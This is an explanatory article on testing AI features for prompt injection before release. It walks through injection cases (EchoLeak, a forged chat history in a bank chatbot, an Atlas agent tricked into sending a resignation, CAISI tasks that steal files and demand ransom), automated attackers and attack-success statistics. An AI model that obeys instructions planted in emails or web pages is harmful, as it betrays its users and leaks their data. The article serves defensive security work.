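# Finding prompt injection vulnerabilities in AI features before public release

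## What is a prompt injection flaw, and why is it hard to find?

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software built on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. It occurs when a model follows an instruction that someone other than the user or developer put in material it reads, such as a web page, email or file. The consequences range from a silly answer to the theft of private data. Companies now build language models into mail programs, browsers and phones, and they try to find these weaknesses before release. Outside researchers look for the ones the companies missed.

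OpenAI learned of the problem on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, an account by the company that reported it. The name caught on later. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed it that September, a day after Riley Goodside had shown GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, abandoning a translation because the passage for translation contained a contrary instruction. (Willison has since credited an online post from May with using the term first.)

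### How a feature assembles its input

In an invented example, a user asks an email summariser what came in overnight. The feature fetches the new messages, and a language model condenses them into a paragraph. A second version can also send mail for the user, which makes it an agent, a model that can take actions through tools, such as sending mail or using a browser.

The application combines text from several sources into one long input for the model. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which might be to write short summaries and list any deadlines. The user's request comes next, followed by the messages. The messages are untrusted input, meaning any content reaching the model that an outsider could have written, and anyone who knows the user's address can add to them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025)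 writes this computation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the instructions, d is the data, and ‖ only joins the two strings. Nothing prevents an outsider from putting instructions into d.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older flaw with this same arrangement. SQL is a language for querying databases. Carelessly built websites paste whatever a visitor types into a SQL command, so a visitor can type in part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program fixes the structure of the command first and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model that would likewise take instructions and data as separate inputs. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation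 of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser separate code from data, and natural language has none. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C makes the same point about the model's inner workings, where there is only ever a "next token" (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

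As a substitute, developers put markers around the system prompt, the user's request and whatever the tools return, and train models to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on conflicts created for this purpose, its score on one internal test of conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

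However, models don't always follow their trained ranking, and how reliably they do so varies widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 staged conflicts, five times each. When a user contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. When text inside an email, file or other tool result contradicted the user, they followed the user in only 69.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the tool text in every such conflict, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B resisted it in 5.4%. Adding a detailed warning to the system prompt about instructions hidden in tool results raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2% but did not change Qwen's result. These models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the averages have probably changed. The variation between models is the more durable finding, and it means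 that a developer who swaps the model under a feature may greatly change the feature's security.

Researchers are still working out why the markers work so unevenly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to identify which marker a stretch of text carried from a model's internal activity. They used identical text under different markers so that the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect. When they then tested user-style text marked as tool output, the classifiers identified it mostly as user text. On this account, a model identifies the source of a text largely by its style, and the official marker is one clue that others can outweigh. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in some the channel made no difference. One model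 that usually favoured the user still had an internal signal of which side would win, and artificially strengthening that signal raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%. A model may therefore have some of the mechanisms for ranking sources without using them to determine its output. Those tests concerned formatting and wording, and it remains unclear whether the result extends to security.

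### Who writes the text, and who is harmed

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker sends a user of the email summariser a message containing an instruction meant for the model. When she makes an ordinary request for a summary, the application fetches the message and the model follows the instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls such a user a benign victim, one who does not knowingly bring the attacker's text into the prompt. Her correspondents may also be harmed if their emails leak.

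In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding text herself, with no third party involved. She may do it to read the developer's confidential system prompt, or to use the company's model for an unrelated job at the company's expense. The attack harms the developer. This happened in September 2022 to a recruitment startup whose Twitter bot used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Willison recorded that members of the public soon got the bot to threaten the president.

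A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its content rules, such as the rule against explaining how to make a weapon. The email feature would then just be a convenient way to reach the model. The jailbreak embarrasses the model's maker, and if the material is dangerous, the harm falls on people who never used the product.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he wrote that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection, because a model saying something disgraceful looks like its vendor's problem. The terms do overlap. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, applies "prompt injection" to any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which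 would include many jailbreaks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports. For testing, though, how an instruction reaches the model matters more than what the attack is called. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions 92.7% of the time, but followed the user over conflicting tool content only 61.2% of the time. A developer who had typed hostile requests into the summariser and seen them fail would have learned little about how it handles hostile instructions in an email.

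### From a wrong summary to a stolen mailbox

The harm the stranger's message can do depends on what the feature is able to do. If the feature can only summarise, a successful attack gives the user a wrong or absurd summary. A summary that presents a fraudulent invoice as genuine could cost her money, but her emails stay in the mailbox and she can open the original. If the feature can also send mail, the same weakness, reached by the same route, means the model can forward her private correspondence to the stranger, in her name, while she waits for her summary.

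David C's rule for judging the damage is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. Willison, writing about agent design in June 2025, advised developers to assume that anyone who gets text in front of the model controls everything it does next, including its tool calls. This overstates the likely outcome for a model that resists most injections, but it is still the right starting point as an upper bound, because it depends on which tools the model has, which a developer can list, rather than on how the model is likely to respond to an injection.

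Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a checklist for data theft based on the same idea. An agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The summariser already meets the first two conditions because an inbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and it meets the third if it can send mail. The third condition is easy to overlook because, as Willison notes, loading an image or offering a link to click can also send data out. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* (2026) describes one such case, which researchers at Aim Security named EchoLeak. A single email planted instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The assistant followed them when the recipient later asked about something unrelated, and the data could leave through an image that the software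 loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Willison counted more than a dozen earlier cases of data theft by injection in well-known products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes are sensible, but the model is still just as likely to follow injected instructions, and the next tool connected to it may create another route. A feature that lacks one of the checklist's three ingredients is also safe only from data theft. An agent can still do harm by deleting messages or sending an abusive one on a stranger's orders, even if no private data leaves.

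### Why ordinary testing fits badly

An ordinary software test supplies an input, compares the output with the expected one, and records a pass or a fail. The result is useful because a program that handled an input correctly yesterday will normally do so today. Inputs also fall into classes, so a tester who has tried zero, a negative number and a very large one in a quantity field has some reason to expect it to handle the numbers in between.

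Neither assumption holds for language models. Applications commonly have the model pick each token partly at random, so the summariser may ignore a hostile email nine times and follow it the tenth. If an injection works once in fifty attempts, a single trial will miss it 98% of the time. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* therefore recommends running each test repeatedly and reporting rates instead of a single verdict. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal, though how informative it is depends on which attacks the testers tried and how often.

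The summariser accepts anything a person can write as input. A malicious request can be phrased in endless ways, and a model that resists one phrasing may follow a very similar one. For this reason, David C warns developers against filters that block known phrases. Willison also criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks. He calls that share a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

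The same difficulty undermines repairs. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might ignore an instruction in an email and so pass a test. It may treat the email as outside material, in which case the phrasing hardly matters. Or it may match the instruction to similar attacks from its training, which protects it only against attacks that resemble those. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on pattern matching, and they point to models with nearly perfect benchmark scores that human attackers later defeated routinely. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect result doesn't show which reason applies to that model, because the benchmark presents its injected instructions in four fixed styles.

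A successful injection also seldom looks like a malfunction. The feature sends an email, as its developers built it to do, and only someone who knows what the user wanted can tell that it should not have. An injection that only makes a summary misreport its source is even harder to notice. McCauley and colleagues found that the models resisted injected attempts to extract information in 80.3% of cases on average, but resisted instructions to misreport what a source contained in only 45.4%. A test that checks only for leaked data would miss a summariser that misreports the contents of emails.

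Testers also can't learn where to look from public records of attacks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the OWASP (2026) list of risks for language model applications, for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed attacks, or if attackers had so far found easier ways to steal.

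### The stages of release

Companies seldom release a new feature to everyone at once, for reasons that go well beyond security. The first stage is internal use, when only the company's staff have the feature. The next is a developer beta, for outside programmers who need to prepare their own software. The third is either a public beta, which any user may install, or a research preview, which users can try while testing continues. General release opens the feature to all its intended users, often through a staged rollout, in which the company adds users in growing groups and can stop or change the feature between groups. Some products skip stages, and each company decides how to use the labels.

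Each release stage changes what the summariser reads and who is examining it. During internal use, it reads employees' inboxes, and colleagues will have written much of the hostile mail as a test. A public beta brings in newsletters, invoices and spam in dozens of languages, along with independent researchers. It also brings in real attackers, who put real mailboxes at risk. In June 2026, Apple had demonstrated an upgraded Siri, which can read a user's messages and act across apps, at its developer conference and planned to release it publicly later that year. Scientific American noted that the assistant combined all the elements of the trifecta and that no independent researchers had yet tested it in real-world use.

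## How do developers test a feature before outsiders see it?

Before the email summariser is released outside the company, people inside try to make it misbehave. This is red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have described how they do this, and OWASP AI Exchange sets out a general procedure. Their accounts together give a rough order of work. The team lists what the feature reads and what it can do, and decides which outcomes would be unacceptable. It then runs known attacks, has people probe the product, and runs an automated attacker against it. The team fixes each confirmed failure and keeps a test for it in the test suite.

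### Listing inputs and actions

The summariser's inputs include the email's text, sender name, subject line and attachments, as well as calendar invitations and anything a connected tool fetches from the web. All of these come from outsiders. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to try injections through every input, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

Testing one type of input doesn't show how a model will handle another. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model Microsoft tested that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused requests for illegal content when they were typed into the text field, but often complied when they were part of an image. This was a jailbreak rather than an injection by a third party, but a team that tested only the text field would have missed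 the weakness.

The second list contains the feature's actions, such as sending, forwarding and deleting mail. Testers can check some of these without running the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending forbidden tool calls straight to the software that grants or denies them. Suppose the summariser should reply only to people already in a conversation. If the mail server accepts a call addressed to a stranger, the rule exists only in the system prompt, and the feature depends on the model to follow it. This kind of check gives the same result every time, so it takes less effort than most other security tests.

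The lists require little more than time from engineers who know the feature, but inputs left off the lists go untested. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that teams report what they left untested and treat each gap as a finding.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft's AI Red Team advise starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, rather than starting with a collection of clever attacks. The team dates from 2018 and by October 2024 had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. In their example, the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and the second use carries far more risk. The model's abilities matter too, since there is little point in testing a small model with attacks too complicated for it to process.

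For the summariser, the unacceptable outcomes might include mail to an address the user didn't choose and a summary that presents a false invoice as genuine. Test software can detect the stray email by monitoring outgoing mail, and OWASP AI Exchange considers such downstream checks more effective than scanning the model's output. A bad summary has no fixed pattern for software to match, so a second model or a person has to read it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where the team brought in specialists.

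The team also has to decide how much failure it would tolerate, preferably before it has results to defend. OWASP AI Exchange bases the verdict on how severe the harm would be and how likely the attack is, and warns against dismissing a severe outcome only because it was rare in testing. Anyone can email the summariser's users, so it is hard to argue that an attack is unlikely. This step finds no flaws by itself, and the effort is mostly discussion. But without it, testers can't tell a failure from merely odd behaviour, and an automated attacker has no goal.

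### Running known attacks

Developers start with attacks from public collections and testing tools. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to set aside attacks that wouldn't matter for the product even if they succeeded, and to adapt the rest. An attack that tries to make the summariser forward an attachment is more informative than one that makes it write a rude poem.

How an attack arrives matters as much as its wording. A test email should follow the same path as real mail, through the same filters, to the same model version with the same system prompt and permissions. Testers should also confirm that the attack text reached the model, because an attack may seem to fail only because the mail connector dropped the attachment containing it.

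Old and simple attacks are worth testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as methods that calculate an attack from a model's internals, and sometimes better. Those methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Testing with known attacks catches the flaws that the least skilled attackers would find, along with set-up mistakes such as a filter left switched off. It won't reveal how the feature handles unpublished attacks.

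Testing mainly takes machine time. The model's answers vary, so the team might run each attack 20 times through each input. With 200 attacks and five inputs, that comes to 20,000 runs for every version of the model. The team also has to run harmless mail through the same set-up, because a summariser that refused to read any message containing an instruction would pass every attack test but would also refuse the many ordinary emails in which colleagues send users instructions.

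### Having people probe the product

Human testers can look at parts of a product that attack collections ignore. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe a banking chatbot that Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, attacked before its release. The testers found an exposed connection to the server, carried out an old-fashioned SQL injection and took control of the database machine. They also noticed that the application accepted the conversation's history back from the user's side without checking it. When they added false system messages to that history, the model treated them as genuine, and the testers could make unauthorised changes to accounts. (The attacker here sat in the user's seat, so this was a form of direct injection.)

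Testers could not have found the database flaw by sending the model hostile prompts. In the other attack, the model relied on a conversation history that the application should have protected. The repairs Daniels and Muneer recommend are conventional too. The server should sign the history cryptographically, so that it can detect changes, and should discard system messages that come from the user's side. They also advise developers to secure the whole pipeline, scan third-party components for known flaws, and connect the application's logs to security monitoring. Mandiant sells this kind of test and chose the case, so the case doesn't show how common such flaws are.

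In a video-processing product, Microsoft's red team got in through an outdated component with a flaw unrelated to AI, and the service's developers updated it and isolated it from the network. In another operation, testers wrote their injections by hand and used their knowledge of the application's internal functions to extract private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone misses weaknesses in the surrounding system and may also turn up attacks that fail against the finished product.

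Testing by skilled people is slow and expensive. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's testers found their first successful injections against Gemini, the company's main language model, by hand. They soon could not keep up, because results varied from run to run and new versions of the model kept arriving.

### Google's automated attackers

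Developers use an automated attacker for the repetitive work of proposing an injection, observing the response and trying again. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the company's test scenario, and Shi and colleagues report the results.

The scenario closely resembles the email summariser. An assistant can read and send mail, and its conversation with a fictitious user contains a private item, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private item to the attacker's address, and fails if it only summarises the email. In a second version, the attacker shares a calendar event with the user, and the attack succeeds if the assistant writes the private item into the event's description.

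The attacker can't change the user's request. It may have information about what the user is likely to ask and what kind of data the assistant holds, but it doesn't have the data itself. So it has to find one text that works across many conversations, much as a real attacker might send the same email to thousands of strangers. For each scenario, Google created 2,000 examples, each with its own conversation and private item, and reserved some for the final test.

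Software scores each attempt. Let yᵢ be the assistant's output in test conversation i, and dᵢ the private item in that conversation. The score A(yᵢ, dᵢ) is 1 if the output contains a working tool call that sends dᵢ to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. Over N test conversations, the attack success rate is the average score:

ASR = (1/N) Σ A(yᵢ, dᵢ)

Google reports this rate for the best text each attacker found. The score is quick to compute and requires no judgment, but it is strict. Gemini often sent the attacker an email that left out the private item, which scored zero even though a stranger's message had made the assistant send it. A developer who counts any email to a stranger as harm would need a different score.

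Google runs three attackers against the model. Two use the probability of the desired response to detect when a failed attempt came close. The third uses only the model's output, which is all a customer would see. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no injection defences, at least one attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and an effective attack text cost less than $10 to produce. The third attacker's success rate was close to 100% in nearly all settings, so hiding the probabilities from customers would provide very little protection. Google uses a fourth tool to turn successful attacks into thousands of varied ones for training.

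Google then used such attacks to harden Gemini 2.5. For each successful attack, it generated a response in which the assistant ignored the injected instruction and finished the user's task, and it trained the model on these examples. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether the resistance would carry over to the calendar tool. The table gives the success rates that Shi and colleagues measured when the attackers searched for new attacks against the hardened model.

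| What the attacker sees | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Probabilities; writes ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Probabilities; writes partly gibberish | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, and the training carried over to the calendar to some extent. But the improvement was very uneven. Attacks containing gibberish almost stopped working, while the best readable attack still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. The improvement had looked much larger on a fixed set of 1,799 older attacks, where success fell from 92% to 18%.

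A written warning did more than the training in the one case where Google compared them. The warning came after the retrieved content and told the model not to reveal private information. It brought the calendar figure for the output-only attacker down to 10.8% on the unhardened Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private details, for instance to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning works better in this simple test, where the attacker needs only one tool call, than it would against longer attacks.

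Google found no noticeable loss of general ability from the training. It cites a public leaderboard score that matched those of other top models, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the same model without the training. Computing costs also limited the work, and Google tested its add-on defences in only one scenario. All these results are for the model alone, while Google's products have further safeguards.

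### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

Google's published scenarios end after one hostile tool call, but a browser agent may take dozens of actions for a single request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker for this harder case. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator and read everything the simulated agent did, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The company hopes this access will let it find flaws before anyone else does.

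The attacker produced hijackings that ran for tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In the published example, a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. This attack leaks no secret, so it would have scored zero in Google's email scenario.

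OpenAI retrained the agent's model on the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users. Those users already had the browser, so OpenAI's earlier testing had left this class of flaw in place. The post is good evidence that the method finds new attacks, but it gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so there is little evidence of how much safer Atlas became.

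OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a more powerful successor, which OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models. The defenders earned rewards for resisting injections and completing their tasks. Each practice scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as a web page banner or part of a file, and what counts as success, so the attacker doesn't have to work out either one. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of that kind, far more than most companies that build features on language models have available.

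### People or machines?

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which were distinct from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. In its post, OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts or hours each side had, and it was judging its own tool. Even so, the gap is so large that software is probably now much better than people at finding words that get past a model, once someone has specified the input, the goal and the score.

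The contest didn't test the ability to specify those things, because OpenAI fixed the scenarios in advance. In the Mandiant case, people noticed, without a scenario directing them to it, that a server accepted a history it should have checked. Bullwinkel and colleagues rely heavily on automation. Their team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates attacks, runs them in bulk, scores the results and helps estimate how often a failure occurs. But they still want people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm.

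They wrote that in January 2025, and software can now do more of the testing. In one of OpenAI's experiments, GPT-Red received a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It practised on a simulated copy, then made the real agent slash the price of an expensive item and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red was attacking a live product, but OpenAI's staff had supplied the goals and the description of the system. A small team building the summariser would do well to have people work on the mail connector, the permissions and the list of harms, and use software to vary the wording of attacks.

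### Fixing flaws and keeping them as tests

At Microsoft the red team only finds flaws, and the product teams repair them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 language models, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness. Google and OpenAI can retrain their models, but the summariser's developer may be renting a model from one of them and would then have to repair the software around it. The developer could remove a permission, for example, or have the feature ask the user before it sends anything. The developer can confirm immediately that a permission is gone by making a direct tool call, but testing a reworded system prompt takes another full round of repeated runs.

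The team then turns each confirmed failure into a regression test, which it reruns after every change to check that the flaw hasn't returned. A flaw can return even when nobody has changed the feature, because the supplier has updated the language model. A more capable model may not be more resistant to attack. Google had run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues found that the models' abilities improved dramatically without a similar improvement in resistance. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

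Regression tests catch only flaws that the team has already found, and they cost more to run as the team adds to them. They also need to be repeated enough times, because a fix that did nothing could easily pass a short retest.

If a company retrains its model on the recorded failures, a rerun may measure little more than how well the model learned those examples. Google kept separate conversations and tools for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a similar precaution for jailbreaks. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The company also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

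The same card drops two older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. That is reasonable for tests meant to compare models, but a regression test is worth keeping even after a long run of passes because it can still catch a relapse. In OpenAI's current tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476. These tests use GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI also trained the model with the GPT-Red approach, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

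Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports injection tests in coding, tool use, desktop control and browsing. Anthropic tested the final model, mostly reusing safety tests from previous releases so that it could compare results. Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in each setting. The security company Gray Swan ran a further benchmark of 37 scenarios, based on attacks from public competitions. Anthropic's products sometimes pass a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the injection tests did the same to match what users get.

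The summariser's developer can use such cards to choose a model, but the cards don't cover the developer's own mail connector, permissions or filters. Mandiant's testers got into the bank through components like these.

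## What does an attack success rate say about a feature?

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, which is an attack success rate of about 0.2%. The same OpenAI safety report also gives a result from Gray Swan's benchmark, where an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Both attack success rates can be correct because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts differed.

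An attack success rate has no clear meaning until the testers fix five conditions. The first is the attacker's goal, since it is probably easier to make the email summariser write an odd sentence than to make it forward a mailbox. The second is what the attacker knows, which might include the user's likely request or the model's answers to earlier attempts. The other three are the number of tries, which defences are switched on, and the rule for judging success. Google, for example, gave no score to a hijacked email that left out the private item.

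Less obvious settings can matter as much. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, which developers call thinking. Gray Swan found that thinking had been on in some tests of Claude models it had labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. In Anthropic's corrected figures for Claude Opus 5 operating a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded in 3.57% of attempts with thinking off and 0.18% with it on. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next token. That makes results easier to repeat, but a product that chooses tokens partly at random may behave differently.

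### AgentDojo and the 2025 hijacking study

AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, sets several of these conditions in advance. It puts an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel booking service, or a team chat on Slack. Each test pairs an ordinary user request with a malicious task that an attacker has planted in something the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the suite with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests.

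When the agent finishes, conventional software checks whether the email went out or the money moved, so no language model has to judge the result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the suite also gives the agent each malicious task openly, as if the user had requested it. This helps to distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that can't do the task. If an agent can't complete a task for its user, it probably can't complete it for an attacker either, and its low attack success rate may rise when the developer installs a more capable model.

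In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to study how to improve such tests. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

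CAISI's staff then wrote new attacks with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed these on a random selection of the user tasks in the workspace setting and kept the rest for the final test, in which the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both measurements, so the earlier 11% success rate mostly reflected the weakness of the old attacks, which *AgentDojo* had called relatively simple.

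The new attacks, which the team wrote for the workspace setting, also worked in the bank, travel and Slack settings. An attacker may therefore need to know little about a particular feature. Attacks written for other features might work on the summariser even if its system prompt is private and its set of tools is unusual.

The study also shows how an average success rate can hide which problems a developer should fix first. CAISI measured five malicious tasks, which together succeeded 57% of the time. In the mildest, the agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In the most elaborate, it emailed the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand. Another task, which made the agent download and run a malicious program, succeeded often and could let an attacker do almost anything else on the user's computer. Stealing the files succeeded much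 less often, but CAISI still advises developers to take it seriously because the damage would be so great.

### How the rate grows with more tries

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that the tries are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is therefore:

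P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. That attack would still fall far short of the 50% reproducibility that OpenAI's bug bounty requires.

Real attempts are seldom independent, however. The table compares the formula's predictions with results published by CAISI, Anthropic and VentureBeat. The VentureBeat figures are for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since superseded. None of these tests included safeguards designed specifically against injection.

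| Test | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, and the error is largest where there were many tries and a high single-try success rate. If the tries on Opus 4.6 had been independent, the attacker would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight tries.

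The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 1%, and applying the formula to that average gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. But the attacker would actually succeed in only about 43% of scenarios, because repetition doesn't help in half of them. In a real example, attackers made 2,800 attempts to hijack Opus 5 as it operated a computer, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and all five successes came in the same scenario. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 38,000.

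The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success if it uses a rate measured on first tries, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a much better chance by the fiftieth. But Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, so an attacker may not get fifty tries. A developer should therefore measure success at several numbers of tries rather than calculate one rate from another. For the summariser, limiting how many messages from one stranger reach the model would reduce the number of tries, though an attacker with many addresses could get round the limit.

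### What zero successes can establish

A test in which every attack fails is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on its size. If the true success rate is p, then n independent tests all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Suppose the summariser's developer runs an attack 20 times and it fails every time. The upper bound is about 3/20, or 15%, so an attack that works once in every eight attempts could have produced this result. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, to lower the bound to 0.1%.

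The upper bound on an attack success rate depends on which attempts count as independent tests. Anthropic built 110 scenarios in which an agent encounters an attack in its web browser, and allowed ten attempts at each. With the company's strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.3%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are similar, and the successes against Opus 5 were clustered, which suggests that such attempts are not separate evidence. Counting only the 110 scenarios gives a bound of 2.7%, which is safer to rely on.

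Even this bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic generated them by attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. A clean result therefore doesn't bound the success rate of an attack developed against Fable 5.1 itself.

A small test also leaves a good deal of uncertainty when the success rate is high. In one test of the language model that runs on Apple's devices, 76 of 100 attacks succeeded. The standard error, which measures how much such a result varies by chance, is √(0.76 × 0.24/100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. With the usual correction for small samples, it runs from about 67% to 83%. A second model on which 70 of 100 attacks succeeded might be no safer. If 760 of 1,000 attacks had succeeded, the interval would narrow to about 73% to 79%.

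Such intervals account only for chance. If a tester writes all 100 attacks in the same style, the interval will be just as narrow as if the attacks were varied, and it still won't account for attacks the tester didn't think of.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Fixed tests use a set list of attacks, while adaptive tests let the attacker change the attack in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences which had held against fixed tests failed against adaptive ones. The CAISI study had found the same weakness in a model, as had Google when its attackers searched for new ways past the hardened Gemini 2.5. Human attackers can also adapt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models.

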